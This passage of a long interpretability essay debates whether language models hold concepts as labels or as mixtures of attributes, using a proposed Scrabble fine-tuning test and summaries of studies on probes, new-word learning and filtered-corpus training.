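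This is a problem for a purely causal definition of having a concept. With a flexible enough map, one could find an elephant variable in almost any network that gives different activations for different sentences, even an untrained one. The map would fail to distinguish two inputs only if they shared exactly the same vector, as chanind's elephant and rabbit do.

One remedy is to permit only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that linear maps are more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. And a linear map would miss any variable the model stores non-linearly.

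Another remedy is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers have tried this with probes, using control tasks, measures of description length and comparisons between probes of different sizes. Sutter and colleagues note that these methods did not settle the debate about probes and advise choosing a method case by case.

The most promising remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. The flexible map did badly when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Ordinary test data hadn't revealed this problem because the maps generalised well to new sentences with familiar names. For an elephant variable, one could fit the map on ordinary elephants and test it on pink or tiny ones. A map that had only memorised sentences would fail, but so would a real elephant circuit if the animals were strange enough, so success is more informative than failure.

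### Which criteria separate the two models

The table compares "elephant" in the thousand-animal model with "giraffe" in the later layers of the drawing model.

| Criterion | Elephant, thousand-animal model | Giraffe, later drawing layers |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about it | Yes | Yes |
| A single projection can read it | Yes | Yes |
| A circuit uses it as a variable of its own | Yes | No |
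| The activations support robust behaviour related to it | Yes, except for very unusual elephants | Yes, if drawing giraffes counts |
| The activations can misrepresent it | Yes | Only by misrepresenting its attributes |
| Copying one direction changes the output as predicted | Yes | No |
| Some map of unlimited flexibility finds it | Yes | Yes |

The criteria that separate the models all depend on a circuit responding to the animal as a whole, which supports Bushnaq's reason for treating the models differently. None of the criteria requires a label component, so chanind has to defend that requirement on other grounds. His best option is to appeal to robustness. By the earlier estimate, the fact circuit still works with three attributes that are atypical of elephants, but fails with four. Yetman accepts that how robust a behaviour must be depends on the task and the environment, so a model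 may have a notion of an elephant for the purposes of an encyclopedia but not for those of fairy tales.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm even when the map between them is very complicated, but they add that such a claim may be true and explain very little. A good explanation should let us predict what the system will do with new inputs and after further training, so its variables must be ones the system itself uses and learns with. Adding a random label for each animal to the thousand-animal model would leave every answer in its column unchanged, except perhaps for the unusual elephants. But the model would then have two places to attach a new fact about elephants, and which one it used would affect its later answers about a pink elephant.

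## The fine-tuning test: teaching the model one new fact

Newgas agreed with chanind that a model which builds elephants entirely out of attributes has no fundamental notion of an elephant, and proposed a way to see what it lacks. Suppose the thousand-animal model has a circuit for the fact that elephants are afraid of mice. The circuit takes grey, big, mammal and the rest of the fifty attributes as input. Suppose a researcher then fine-tunes the model on which animals have high Scrabble scores. None of the fifty attributes predicts this, because a score depends on spelling. "Zebra" is worth 16 points and "horse" only 8, although the two animals are much alike. "Elephant" is worth 13, which we can count as high.

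The argument then has three steps:

1. Fine-tuning squeezes a new attribute, "high-scoring", into the activation vector of every animal that has it. The other directions may rotate a little to make room.
2. The mouse circuit still reads the original fifty attributes. The new dataset contains nothing about animals' fears, so training gives this circuit no reason to change.
3. Circuits that form during fine-tuning only ever receive elephants that are also high-scoring, so they come to read fifty-one attributes.

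The third step follows because training corrects a circuit's input weights in proportion to the activation vector the circuit receives. A new circuit therefore learns to respond to whatever that vector always contains when an elephant is present.

Before fine-tuning, an interpretability tool could label the fifty-attribute direction "elephant". Afterwards, there are two directions to explain, and their circuits share only a list of attributes. Newgas concluded that the model had no concept of an elephant for the new fact to attach to. In a model with a label component, a researcher could remove every attribute and still find the label in both circuits, so it would make sense to say both circuits are about the same thing.

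### Ordinary directions move too

Bushnaq had not thought of this case and agreed that researchers should watch for it. He wrote that a tool would be bad if it treated the two circuits as reading the same feature, and that it should show two related but distinct directions.

He argued, however, that the same mismatch can arise in a model of the usual kind, whose elephant direction isn't built from attributes. Fine-tuning adds features, and some that occur alongside elephants may end up too close to the elephant direction. The model can reduce the interference by moving the elephant direction slightly. A circuit learned in fine-tuning then reads the new direction, while the mouse circuit still reads the old one. If training would update the mouse circuit because that lowers the loss, it should do so in the attribute model as well. So if a mismatch proves that a model has no notion of an elephant,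 the usual kind of model has none either.

On a second reading, Bushnaq decided he had misunderstood. Newgas seemed to be relying on a difference in kind between the two mismatches. When an ordinary direction drifts, the change has no particular meaning, but when the attribute model learns about Scrabble, the change is exactly "high-scoring". Bushnaq didn't see why this should matter, as long as the tool is precise enough to measure how far apart the directions are.

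### How far apart they are

Suppose the fifty attributes contribute equally to the elephant direction and lie at right angles to one another. The new attribute has the same strength and is at right angles to all of them. The old direction is then a sum of fifty equal parts and the new one a sum of fifty-one, so the cosine between them is

cos θ = 50 / (√50 × √51) = √(50/51) ≈ 0.99

which is an angle of about 8 degrees. An ordinary elephant direction that drifted by 8 degrees would have the same cosine with its old position, so a tool that measures only similarity can't tell the two cases apart.

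The cosine also depends on things unrelated to whether the model has a notion of an elephant. With seven attributes instead of fifty, the cosine falls to √(7/8), or 0.94, and the angle grows to 21 degrees. If fine-tuning stores "high-scoring" as strongly as the fifty old attributes combined, the cosine is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees.

The model's behaviour doesn't distinguish the circuits either. If both are scaled so that an ordinary elephant scores 1, an elephant that has lost twenty-five of its original attributes scores 25/50, or 0.50, on the mouse circuit and 26/51, or 0.51, on the new one. As an elephant loses attributes, both facts therefore disappear from the model's output at almost the same point, just as they would if they were about the same thing.

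The structure of the mismatch does help predict errors. The new circuit gives "high-scoring" a weight of 1/√51, or 0.14. A text about a Scrabble game may activate that attribute at full strength without mentioning an elephant, which adds 0.14 to the new circuit's reading and nothing to the mouse circuit's. After an ordinary drift of 8 degrees, the mismatch is just as large but lies along a random direction. In a layer with a thousand dimensions, any one feature typically overlaps with that direction by about 0.03, so activating the feature adds only about 0.004 to the reading. Someone who knows that the mismatch consists of "high-scoring" can therefore predict which texts will make the two circuits' readings differ.

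Bushnaq was too quick to dismiss this difference. But 0.14 is no more than the usual interference from another animal, and the filter removes it, so the difference is weak evidence that the model has no notion of an elephant.

### Taking the attributes away

A better check follows from what Newgas said about labels. Let a be the elephant's activation vector, and let P project any vector onto the space that all the attribute directions span, including "high-scoring". The researcher computes the remainder

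r = a − Pa

and feeds it to both circuits. In the original thousand-animal model, r is zero for every animal, so neither circuit responds.

The result differs in Bushnaq's variant with 100 dimensions, where fifty hold the attributes and fifty hold a random direction for each animal. Suppose the two halves are equally strong and each circuit reads both. An ordinary elephant scores 1 on the mouse circuit, and its remainder scores 0.5. The circuit learned in fine-tuning gives the remainder almost the same score, because "high-scoring" makes up only a small part of what it reads. Another animal's remainder typically scores about 0.07 above or below zero on either circuit. The researcher has to measure these scores before the filter, because a filter that subtracts 0.5 would reduce the score of the elephant's remainder to zero and hide the label.

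This variant passes Newgas's test. But Bushnaq attributed the problem with dictionaries to circuits that use a meaningful arrangement of directions, whether or not each animal also has a label.

The check depends on which attributes are on the list. If the list leaves out wrinkled skin, wrinkled skin stays in the remainder and may trigger both circuits, in which case the researcher would mistake it for a label. If the list is too long, the researcher can miss a label that does exist. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, 4,000 independent attribute directions span the whole space, so removing them leaves nothing, whatever the model contains. The researcher therefore needs to compare the result with what remains after removing an equal number of random directions.

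### Where fine-tuning puts a fact

Some evidence supports the second step of the argument, that old circuits stay as they were. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small models whose abilities they knew beforehand, including some they had compiled from a program. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a second letter, and could make the two counts always differ by the same amount. The model could then get the new answers right by counting the first letter and adding a constant.

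Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training a little further on the original kind of data, could bring the old behaviour back.

But a wrapper works on the old circuit's output, so it is not quite the new circuit that Newgas imagined. If every animal that fears mice happens to be high-scoring, a fine-tuned model could work out the score from the fear. The old and new circuits would then be closely connected through "afraid of mice" rather than through an elephant. The model would also give the wrong score for a low-scoring animal that fears mice.

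Circuits learned in pretraining can also use facts learned in fine-tuning. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) give the example of a model fine-tuned on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo". When asked which language people in John Doe's city speak, the model correctly answers Japanese. In their account, some components store the new fact as a change in their weights, while others, formed during pretraining, query the stored fact and process the result. The older circuits can use the new fact because they haven't changed. Feng and colleagues also found that a model can learn a fact in early or late layers, with different kinds of generalisation in each case.

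*Dynamic Weight Grafting* locates such facts by copying selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one. It distinguishes two routes. The model can add the new information while it processes the name of the person or thing, or recall it at the last position before the answer. Some cases need both routes, and in others either is enough.

The Scrabble argument depends on the first route. If the model adds "high-scoring" while it processes the word "elephant", later circuits receive fifty-one attributes. If it only recalls the score at the end, the elephant's vector may stay as it was, and the new circuit can read the same fifty attributes as the mouse circuit. The mismatch then disappears, although the model still has no label. Newgas presented the extra attribute as only one way the model could learn the scores, though.

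### A city known only by its distances

Other experiments reverse the test by giving the model a new name and checking whether it connects that name to what it already knows. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on distances and compass directions between known cities and five hidden ones, including Paris, which were given names like "City 50337". Each hidden city had 5,045 examples. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, so that no close neighbour would reveal the answer.

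Across ten fine-tuned models, the average error on distances to other faraway cities was 283 kilometres. The models could also often name the hidden city, its country and what people ate there, although no training example had said that City 50337 was Paris. They did consistently better than a baseline that measured how often they gave the same answers to questions about the other hidden places. But the ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and when what they had to infer was more complicated.

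The model evidently connected the new name to its existing knowledge about Paris, but it didn't need a label for Paris to do so. Distances and directions give only a position, and a model that stored Paris purely as a set of attributes, including its latitude and longitude, could use that position to retrieve France and French food.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated what changes inside a model in such cases. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B by training a small add-on in one layer and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They then compared what the add-on contributed at forty positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions nearly always lay along the same line, so the add-on was in effect adding one fixed vector.

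They then trained such vectors directly, without the add-on. In the tasks with hidden cities and functions, they added the vector only at the codename, and it did as well as the add-on or better. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the original model already represents the hidden concept, that its circuits use this representation, and that training merely finds a vector that pushes the codename towards it. On this account, fine-tuning gives existing circuits a new input and may create no new circuit to compare them with.

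In one task, the codename stood for a function, such as dividing by four, and the model saw only the function's inputs and outputs. An obvious guess for the trained vector was the activations for the function's real name minus those for the codename, since adding this difference should turn the codename into the real name. The difference worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very little similarity to it. Vectors from separate training runs on the same function also had low similarity to one another.

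Two vectors can have the same effect on a model's circuits with almost no similarity between them. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the direction that the relevant circuits read, and are otherwise random. The circuits get 0.3 from each, but the cosine between the vectors is only about 0.09. Conversely, the old and new elephant directions can differ by a whole attribute and still have a cosine of 0.99.

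### A new word in a frozen model

In the Scrabble test, learning the new fact could also change the model's old circuits. We can rule this out by freezing the model and training only the vector for one new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) presented this method as a proof of concept. When a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the output stays exactly the same.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. Each concept had 2,100 training examples that paired a request for the new kind of answer with a suitable response. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples, but only 36% for long answers. Since everything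 except the new word was frozen, circuits the model already had must have produced these changes.

The model could also describe some of the new words. When the researchers replaced the words in prompts with its longer descriptions, these closed 83% of the gap on average. In an early result, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" then cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The new word had evidently become linked to something the model associates with brevity, though few people would have guessed that the model would call it "lack". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, nobody yet knows when models can give such descriptions.

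These concepts are styles of answering, but the method would also work for kinds of thing, such as elephants. A researcher could keep the model frozen, train a new word only on texts about an animal that is afraid of mice, and then ask where the animal lives. If the model answers "Africa", the fear and habitat circuits probably read much the same direction. That would be good evidence of an elephant concept by Bushnaq's standard. It wouldn't satisfy chanind, because the model would give the same answer if both circuits read a mixture of attributes instead of a label for elephants.

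### New facts with arbitrary answers

The experiment closest to the Scrabble test is in Mehri and Schütze (2026), *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. If Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra", Paris was paired with "crab". They fine-tuned the model on pairs for some of the places, describing each animal as the place's emblem in a novel, and never mentioned continents or the replacement rule. Then they asked the model for the emblem of a place left out of fine-tuning, such as Munich.

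A model can answer "crab" for Munich only if the new fact about Paris attached to something that Paris and Munich share. In eleven models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, how well the new answer transferred varied greatly across 70 relations. The best predictor was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as Europe, from the model before fine-tuning (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model). How well the model could state the original answer was a weaker predictor (correlations of 0.63 to 0.74).

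Mistakes followed the same pattern. Giving Munich the zebra, for example, corresponded to placing it in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

An earlier experiment also found that a model can state a fact without being able to build on it. The model in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) had memorised invented biographies with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it still answered almost no questions correctly about the other half, unless the original text had presented the facts in varied ways.

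Mehri and Schütze's findings make it less plausible that a new fact needs a label to attach to. A probe can read "elephant" from the thousand-animal model even though the direction is only a mixture of attributes, so one would expect a new fact about some elephants to extend to others. But their evidence is correlational, and they did not remove the readable direction to see whether the new facts stopped spreading. Their probe also used only the sixteen directions along which the places or other subjects varied most. It could read Europe from a label or from a mixture of language, climate and position, and its accuracy doesn't show which of these it used.

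### Running the test directly

No one appears to have published a run of the Scrabble test itself. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* uses a similar setup, a controlled set of invented subjects and attributes followed by fine-tuning, but it is about how models come to recall facts in new prompt formats.

A direct test would not need a large model. It would be easier in a small network that passes everything about an animal through a single layer, because a language model can look back at earlier words instead of keeping a label in the vector. It might go like this:

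1. Invent 200 animals, each with a different combination of 20 yes-or-no attributes. Choose each animal's fear and home at random, so that neither follows from a simple rule about attributes.
2. Train two networks to report an animal's attributes, fear and home. The first receives only the attributes. The second also receives a name, and some of its examples are enchanted animals, whose attributes have changed but whose fear and home still go with the name.
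3. Fine-tune both networks on whether each animal is high-scoring, decided by the toss of a coin. Use only ordinary animals. Fine-tune copies on unrelated data to measure how far the directions drift anyway.
4. Remove all the attribute directions from the layer, and compare how strongly an elephant's remainder and other animals' remainders trigger the old fear circuit and the new score circuit.

The layer should have perhaps sixty dimensions, so that removing about twenty attributes leaves room for a label. The researcher should also run the fourth step on the fear circuit before fine-tuning. The first network might have formed a label without pressure to, since it could combine the attributes into an elephant detector and write the result along its own direction. The second network might have learned to handle enchanted animals in some other way.

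If the remainder triggers both circuits in the second network and neither in the first, the result is what Newgas would predict. But the second network could easily give a mixed result. Its fear circuit learned from enchanted animals, so it had to rely on the label and ignore the attributes. The score circuit learns only from ordinary animals, whose label and attributes always occur together, so it may end up relying half on the label and half on the attributes. An enchanted elephant that has lost its usual attributes would then score 1 on the fear circuit and 0.5 on the score circuit. After the usual filter, the network would still output that the animal is afraid of mice but not that it is high-scoring. This would happen even though the network has a label, because the fine-tuning data never included an unusual elephant. Adding a few enchanted animals to that data should correct the problem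 in the second network. In the first network, which receives no names, it could not help once too many attributes had changed.

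## Experiments on models trained without the concept

The Scrabble test needs a model whose training the researcher controls from the start. Researchers who study how language models learn grammar have trained many such models to find out whether a model can learn a construction it has never seen. They delete every example of the construction from a body of text (a corpus), train a small model from scratch on the rest, and test it on the construction. This is meant to keep the concept out of all the training data, not just the fine-tuning data.

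Grammar suits this method because a program can find most constructions from word order and parts of speech. Removing elephants would be much harder, because a filter would have to catch the word itself and also mentions of tusks, ivory, Dumbo and Hannibal's march over the Alps. The experiments are therefore mostly about concepts in a loose sense, such as the rule that "these" goes with a plural noun. They are still relevant to concepts like the elephant, because they test whether a model can correctly handle something that its training never singled out.

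### A phrase the model never saw

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days". In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained small language models on a 100-million-word corpus, with and without this construction. Their search program found 2,448 examples, in about 0.02% of the corpus's utterances. After deleting these, they repeated other sentences so that every model saw the same amount of text.

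The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. A model got a phrase right if it scored the phrase above four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score measured how much more probable a phrase was under the model than the frequencies of its words would suggest. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the phrases right, and models that had seen no examples of the construction got 47%.

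Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, or (1/2)⁴, but 20% is a fairer baseline. Their figure treats the four comparisons as independent, although all four involve the same correct phrase. If the five versions received random scores, the correct one would come first one time in five. The filtered models also score well above 20%. Simple models that predict each word from only the previous one or three words scored 0%, so short word sequences alone don't explain the result.

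Another possible explanation is that the filter missed some examples. In a hand-checked sample, it caught 17 out of 18, and at that rate about 140 would have stayed in the corpus. Misra and Mahowald allowed for 300 by replacing that many of the phrases with a scrambled version and retraining the models. The scores barely changed. This is reassuring, but the control is a little lenient because the rest of English supports "a beautiful five days" and not the scrambled order, so a model might learn more from 300 genuine examples than from 300 scrambled ones.

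Other models were trained with all the examples rearranged into the order "five beautiful a days". They scored 37% on that order, lower than the filtered models scored on a real construction that was missing from their training data. The filtered models must have learned something relevant from other sentences.

The models learned about the unseen construction partly from phrases that treat a plural measurement as one thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases like these, the models gave the unseen construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text lowered the probability less. Phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look most like the missing construction, had almost no effect.

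The models also relied on a shallower cue. In this corpus, "a" and "an" come before adjectives about 14.6 times as often as before numerals. A model that had learned only this pattern would reject "a five beautiful days" and "a five days", two of the four faulty versions. Evening out the two frequencies lowered the scores considerably.

The filtered models build something new from parts they learned elsewhere, as the animal-drawing network does when it draws a unicorn. Misra and Mahowald tested only the models' preferences, so their results don't show whether the models have a variable for the construction as a whole. The parts explain much of the models' success, so there is little reason to assume that such a variable exists.

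### Filters that leave the rule in place

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training*, applied the method to fifteen grammatical phenomena in a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million words. They tested the models on sentence pairs from the BLiMP benchmark. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other isn't, so guessing would score about 50%. Filtering generally had only a modest effect. They concluded that language models generalize from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that don't contain the phenomenon but carry information about it.

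Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, retested the published models trained on the full corpus. These scored 93.5% on agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "this sketch", and 72.9% on agreement between a subject and a verb separated by a relative clause. Models can therefore learn both at this scale, but the second score has much less room to drop when the corpus is filtered.

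Some of the filters, those for determiners, passives and irregular plurals, also deleted the construction only when it contained words from the test. Dai and colleagues give "It is not positioned to compete with those products" as indirect evidence for "this sketch", because "products" isn't on the list of test nouns. But "those products" is an ordinary instance of the same agreement rule. A model trained on this corpus has seen the rule many times and lacks only certain words in certain positions. Its success shows that it can extend a rule to familiar words, a much weaker result than acquiring a rule it has never seen.

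Patil and colleagues showed that useful indirect evidence exists, but not which sentences provide it. Dai and colleagues looked for these sentences with influence functions, which estimate how the model would have changed if a given sentence had been missing from its training. For sentence i, the estimate is

f(without i) − f ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here f is the model's loss on the grammar test and N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ describes how the loss on sentence i varies with the model's weights, q does the same for the loss on the grammar test, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Roughly, a sentence has a large influence if learning it moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the grammar test. Dai and colleagues adjusted the scores so that a few sentences with very large gradients wouldn't dominate.

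For each phenomenon, the researchers set aside the direct examples, deleted the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained. For all fifteen phenomena in all five sets of models, accuracy on new test pairs fell more than it did when they deleted random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

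Deleting the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered scores on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 for deleting another phenomenon's evidence. The deleted sentences also shared more structure with the phenomenon than random sentences did, and deleting sentences chosen for shared vocabulary lowered scores less. A general loss of useful text is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

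Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters had let into the 60,000. More importantly, they left the known direct examples in the corpus when they retrained. Their experiment therefore shows that a model relies on related sentences even when it has direct examples, but not how well a model would do with related sentences alone, which the original filtering experiments were meant to measure.

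Many of the largest drops were for phenomena the models had hardly learned. On one kind of question, for example, the models scored 31% before any deletion. An exception was a set of sentences with "only", where accuracy started at 82% and the extra drop was 42 points. A good score can therefore depend heavily on a small part of the training data.

### New words with nothing to go on

Researchers can add a word that is new to the model and control every sentence in which it appears, instead of deleting examples. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) inserted sentences containing invented words into a Wikipedia corpus of 16 million words, repeating each sentence up to 100 times. They then tested seven grammatical phenomena, including whether the model treated the invented word "wug" as feminine and paired it with "herself".

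Some models were trained on the correct test sentence itself, such as "wug has devoted herself". Others were trained on a sentence with the same structure but different words, such as "wug is painting herself", or on one that gave the same information through a different structure, such as "wug judges her work". Training on the test sentence worked, although some phenomena needed many more repetitions than others. Training on a sentence with the same structure but different words worked for about half of the phenomena, and training on a sentence with a different structure mostly failed.

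In one case, more evidence made the model worse at learning that an invented verb takes an object, as in "some trees wugged the car". This evidence had a different structure, with the object earlier in the sentence and a clause such as "no prey can wug" after it. The more often the model saw such sentences, the more it preferred the test sentence without an object. Oba and colleagues suggest that it had learned from word order that nothing follows the verb.

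The filtering experiments used a quite different task, which may explain why these results seem to contradict them. Misra and Mahowald's models had already learned every word in "a beautiful five days" and had to judge a new arrangement of them. Oba and colleagues represented each invented word by a special symbol whose vector started out random, so it gave the model no information about the word and was, compared with the thousand-animal model, a label with no attributes.

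In a further test, before the model had seen any sentences containing the symbol, it scored 47.0% on whether the symbol went with "this" or "these". When Oba and colleagues added an "s" to plural forms, the score rose to 80.5%. With invented words made of ordinary English letter sequences, it was about 90%. A familiar attribute, the ending, let the model apply its knowledge of number to a word it had never seen, whereas chanind thought that a concept needs a label of its own.

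### Filtering billions of words

All these corpora are tiny by modern standards. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) filtered corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens, mainly to test whether influence functions identify the right training sentences. They also note that Oba and colleagues' results conflict with those of the filtering experiments, and ask whether the earlier successes reflected real generalization or leftover patterns of neighbouring words.

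Sindlinger and colleagues filtered examples of four phenomena out of the training data. With the two largest corpora, at 1.3 and 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of them. The exception was the choice between sentences such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". They suspect that their filter missed some examples, and they also found that models learn this phenomenon easily.

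The clearest loss was for words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. In most varieties of English, "I'm not playing anymore" is fine but "I'm playing anymore" isn't. With 5.6 billion tokens, the model scored 86% if it had seen such sentences and 54% if it hadn't. The test had only 100 pairs, so the margin of error on the 54% is about ten points either way.

The result for questions is less informative because the model had learned little that filtering could remove. It had to prefer "Which girls ran?" to "Which ran girls?", and its accuracy was only 58.7% when trained on the full corpus and 44.5% when trained on the filtered one.

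On these two phenomena, the filtered models' scores also rose steadily with the size of the corpus. For words such as "anymore", models trained on the four corpora scored 18%, 26%, 46% and 54%. At 18%, the model usually preferred the wrong sentence. One likely reason is that the test adds up the words' log-probabilities, which puts the longer sentence at a disadvantage, and "I'm not playing anymore" has an extra word. If so, a model that knows nothing about "anymore" should score well below 50%, and 54% could reflect a good deal of learning. Sindlinger and colleagues report that other ways of scoring didn't change their conclusions. But on both phenomena the filtered models were still learning something relevant from the larger corpora, either from related sentences or from examples the filter missed.

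Their study therefore leaves open the question about the earlier successes. It used different phenomena and only one training run for each corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues chose phenomena that depend on a small set of words or on rare types of sentence, so that a filter could isolate them. These phenomena probably have few close relatives elsewhere in the corpus, whereas "a beautiful five days" has tens of thousands. Filtering probably does the most harm when the remaining text contains the least related material to learn from, so both results can be right.

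Sindlinger and colleagues also filtered out facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They deleted every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one, unless that name was very common. A model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right answer first among an average of about 32 candidates in three differently worded sentences.

Filtering removed 261 facts from the model trained on Wikipedia. Going by the reported percentages, the unfiltered model knew about 660, so roughly 60% survived. Some may have survived because the filter missed an unusual spelling, and others because the model could guess a common answer. Filtering also corrected some mistakes. For instance, once Warsaw was filtered out, it no longer competed with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. A model can therefore answer correctly without knowing the fact, because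 a competing answer was removed.

### Information that training never required

The experiments so far measured what models do, but others have looked inside models for a property that training gave them no reason to represent. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They restricted the training data so that a chosen property never varied. In one version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. They then trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences.

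The table compares the accuracy of probes on one of the networks with their accuracy on the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
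| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference, but starting the network from pretrained word vectors did. Those vectors came from ordinary text containing every tense, so a researcher who looked only at the figure of 82.8% might have credited the network's own training with information that came from the vectors.

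The probes still beat guessing with random word vectors, so that explanation can't account for the remaining accuracy. To see how this can happen, Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, either "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still identify which strings contained a "c" considerably better than by guessing.

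The letter was part of the network's input, and the task did not require the network to discard it. Smaller networks solved the task equally well but kept less information about the letter. Whether an unneeded property remains readable therefore depends partly on the network's size.

This matters for the elephant example because Bushnaq's fifty-dimensional space has no spare dimensions for a label. But in a real language model, the word "elephant" usually enters the network with its own vector, and a layer has thousands of dimensions. Something like a label could easily remain alongside the attributes, even if no prediction depended on it. A researcher who found it would have found what chanind asked for, but it might have no more effect on the model's answers than the letter "c".

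There are parallels in vision. Xu and colleagues (2021) trained an image network on pictures with the faces removed, and some of its units still responded selectively to faces, which shows that this selectivity doesn't require experience of faces. Selectivity can even arise without any training, as other researchers have found units that prefer a particular number of objects in image networks with random weights.

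A unit can respond most strongly to a particular number of dots without being trained to count. Suppose one unit's response equals the number of dots in a picture, n, and another responds only to dots beyond the third, with a strength of n − 3. If a later unit receives the first response minus twice the second, its values for one to five dots are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so it responds most to three. In a large network with random weights, some units will have roughly suitable connections by chance.

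A researcher finds such units by showing the network pictures sorted by number and picking out the units that respond to a particular number, so the researcher supplies the category, as with a probe. An untrained network doesn't perform any task, so it can't be using "three" for anything. To find out what the face network uses its units for, one would have to disable them and see which of its ordinary classifications got worse. The units might detect round objects with dark patches, which would be useful for recognizing many things other than faces.

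### Absent or merely hidden

A model that fails to answer questions about elephants may never have learned about them, or it may have learned about them and then been trained not to answer. One way to tell the difference is to fine-tune the model on the missing knowledge and count how many examples it needs to reach a given score. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory in much the same way in the 1880s, by comparing how long it took to learn a list of syllables with how long it took to relearn it later.

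Suppose a filtered model needs 1,000 examples to answer 90% of questions about elephants correctly, and a model trained to hide its knowledge needs only 50. The second model probably still has most of the knowledge. This is plausible because Jain and colleagues found that a little further training could restore an ability that fine-tuning had only hidden behind a "wrapper".

Anyone can download an open-weight model and continue training it, so a safeguard that only hides dangerous knowledge may not last long. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering such knowledge out of the pretraining data and argues that the resulting safeguards resist tampering. High resistance would fit the knowledge being absent better than it being hidden, but would still only show that the knowledge is hard to restore.

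Fast relearning is limited evidence, because a model can also learn quickly from related knowledge. Misra and Mahowald's filtered models scored 47% before seeing any examples, so they would have a head start over a model that knew nothing relevant. Slow relearning is ambiguous as well. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks that had learned addition in a distributed form took longer to learn subtraction than fresh networks did. The researcher should therefore also teach both models something new to them, such as a scrambled construction, to measure how fast each one learns in general.

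A stricter test is to teach only some of the missing facts and ask about the others. If retraining a model on where elephants live also brings back an arbitrary fact about them that was not in the new data, the model must have stored that fact all along. A model never trained on the fact could get it right only by guessing. This test works best with facts that don't follow from an animal's attributes, such as the randomly chosen fears in the proposed Scrabble experiment.

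Relearning can't settle the dispute between chanind and Bushnaq, however, because they disagree about a model that has the facts and outputs them freely. Such a model has nothing to relearn, whether its circuits retrieve those facts through a label or a mixture of attributes.

### Looking for a variable in use

The filtering experiments show that models behave correctly, and the probes and selective units show that information about the concept can be read from their activations. Neither kind of evidence shows that a model uses a variable for the missing concept. Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress properties during training to see whether task performance fell, but their method didn't remove the properties completely.

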